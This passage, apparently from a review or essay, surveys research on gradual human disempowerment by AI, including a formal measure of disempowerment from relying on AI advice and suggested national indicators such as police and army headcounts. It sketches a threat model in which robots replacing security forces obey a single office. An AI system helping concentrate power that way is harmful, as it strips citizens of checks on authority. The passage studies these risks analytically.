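There is almost no evidence on general-purpose robots. According to the same review, no credible study can yet show how many social problems they will create. Few humanoids do productive work yet, so there has been little chance for them to weaken anyone's bargaining power.

Research on intellectual work is further along, but deals mostly with individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with chatbots for signs that people are giving up their own judgement or values. It suggests that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output reflected human values less well. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formal measure for one person who relies on AI advice:

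disempowerment = what the person could achieve without the AI − what they can expect to achieve with it

Both amounts use the person's original goals. The result is negative if the advice helps, so relying on AI doesn't automatically count as disempowerment. Applying the measure to a whole country would be much harder, because citizens have conflicting goals.

Governments could begin by tracking what share of their revenue comes from people's wages and spending, and how many people their police and armies need. The revenue figure would be misleading by itself, since Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and remains a democracy. A sharp fall in the number of police and soldiers would be more worrying, especially if the robots replacing them took orders from a single office.
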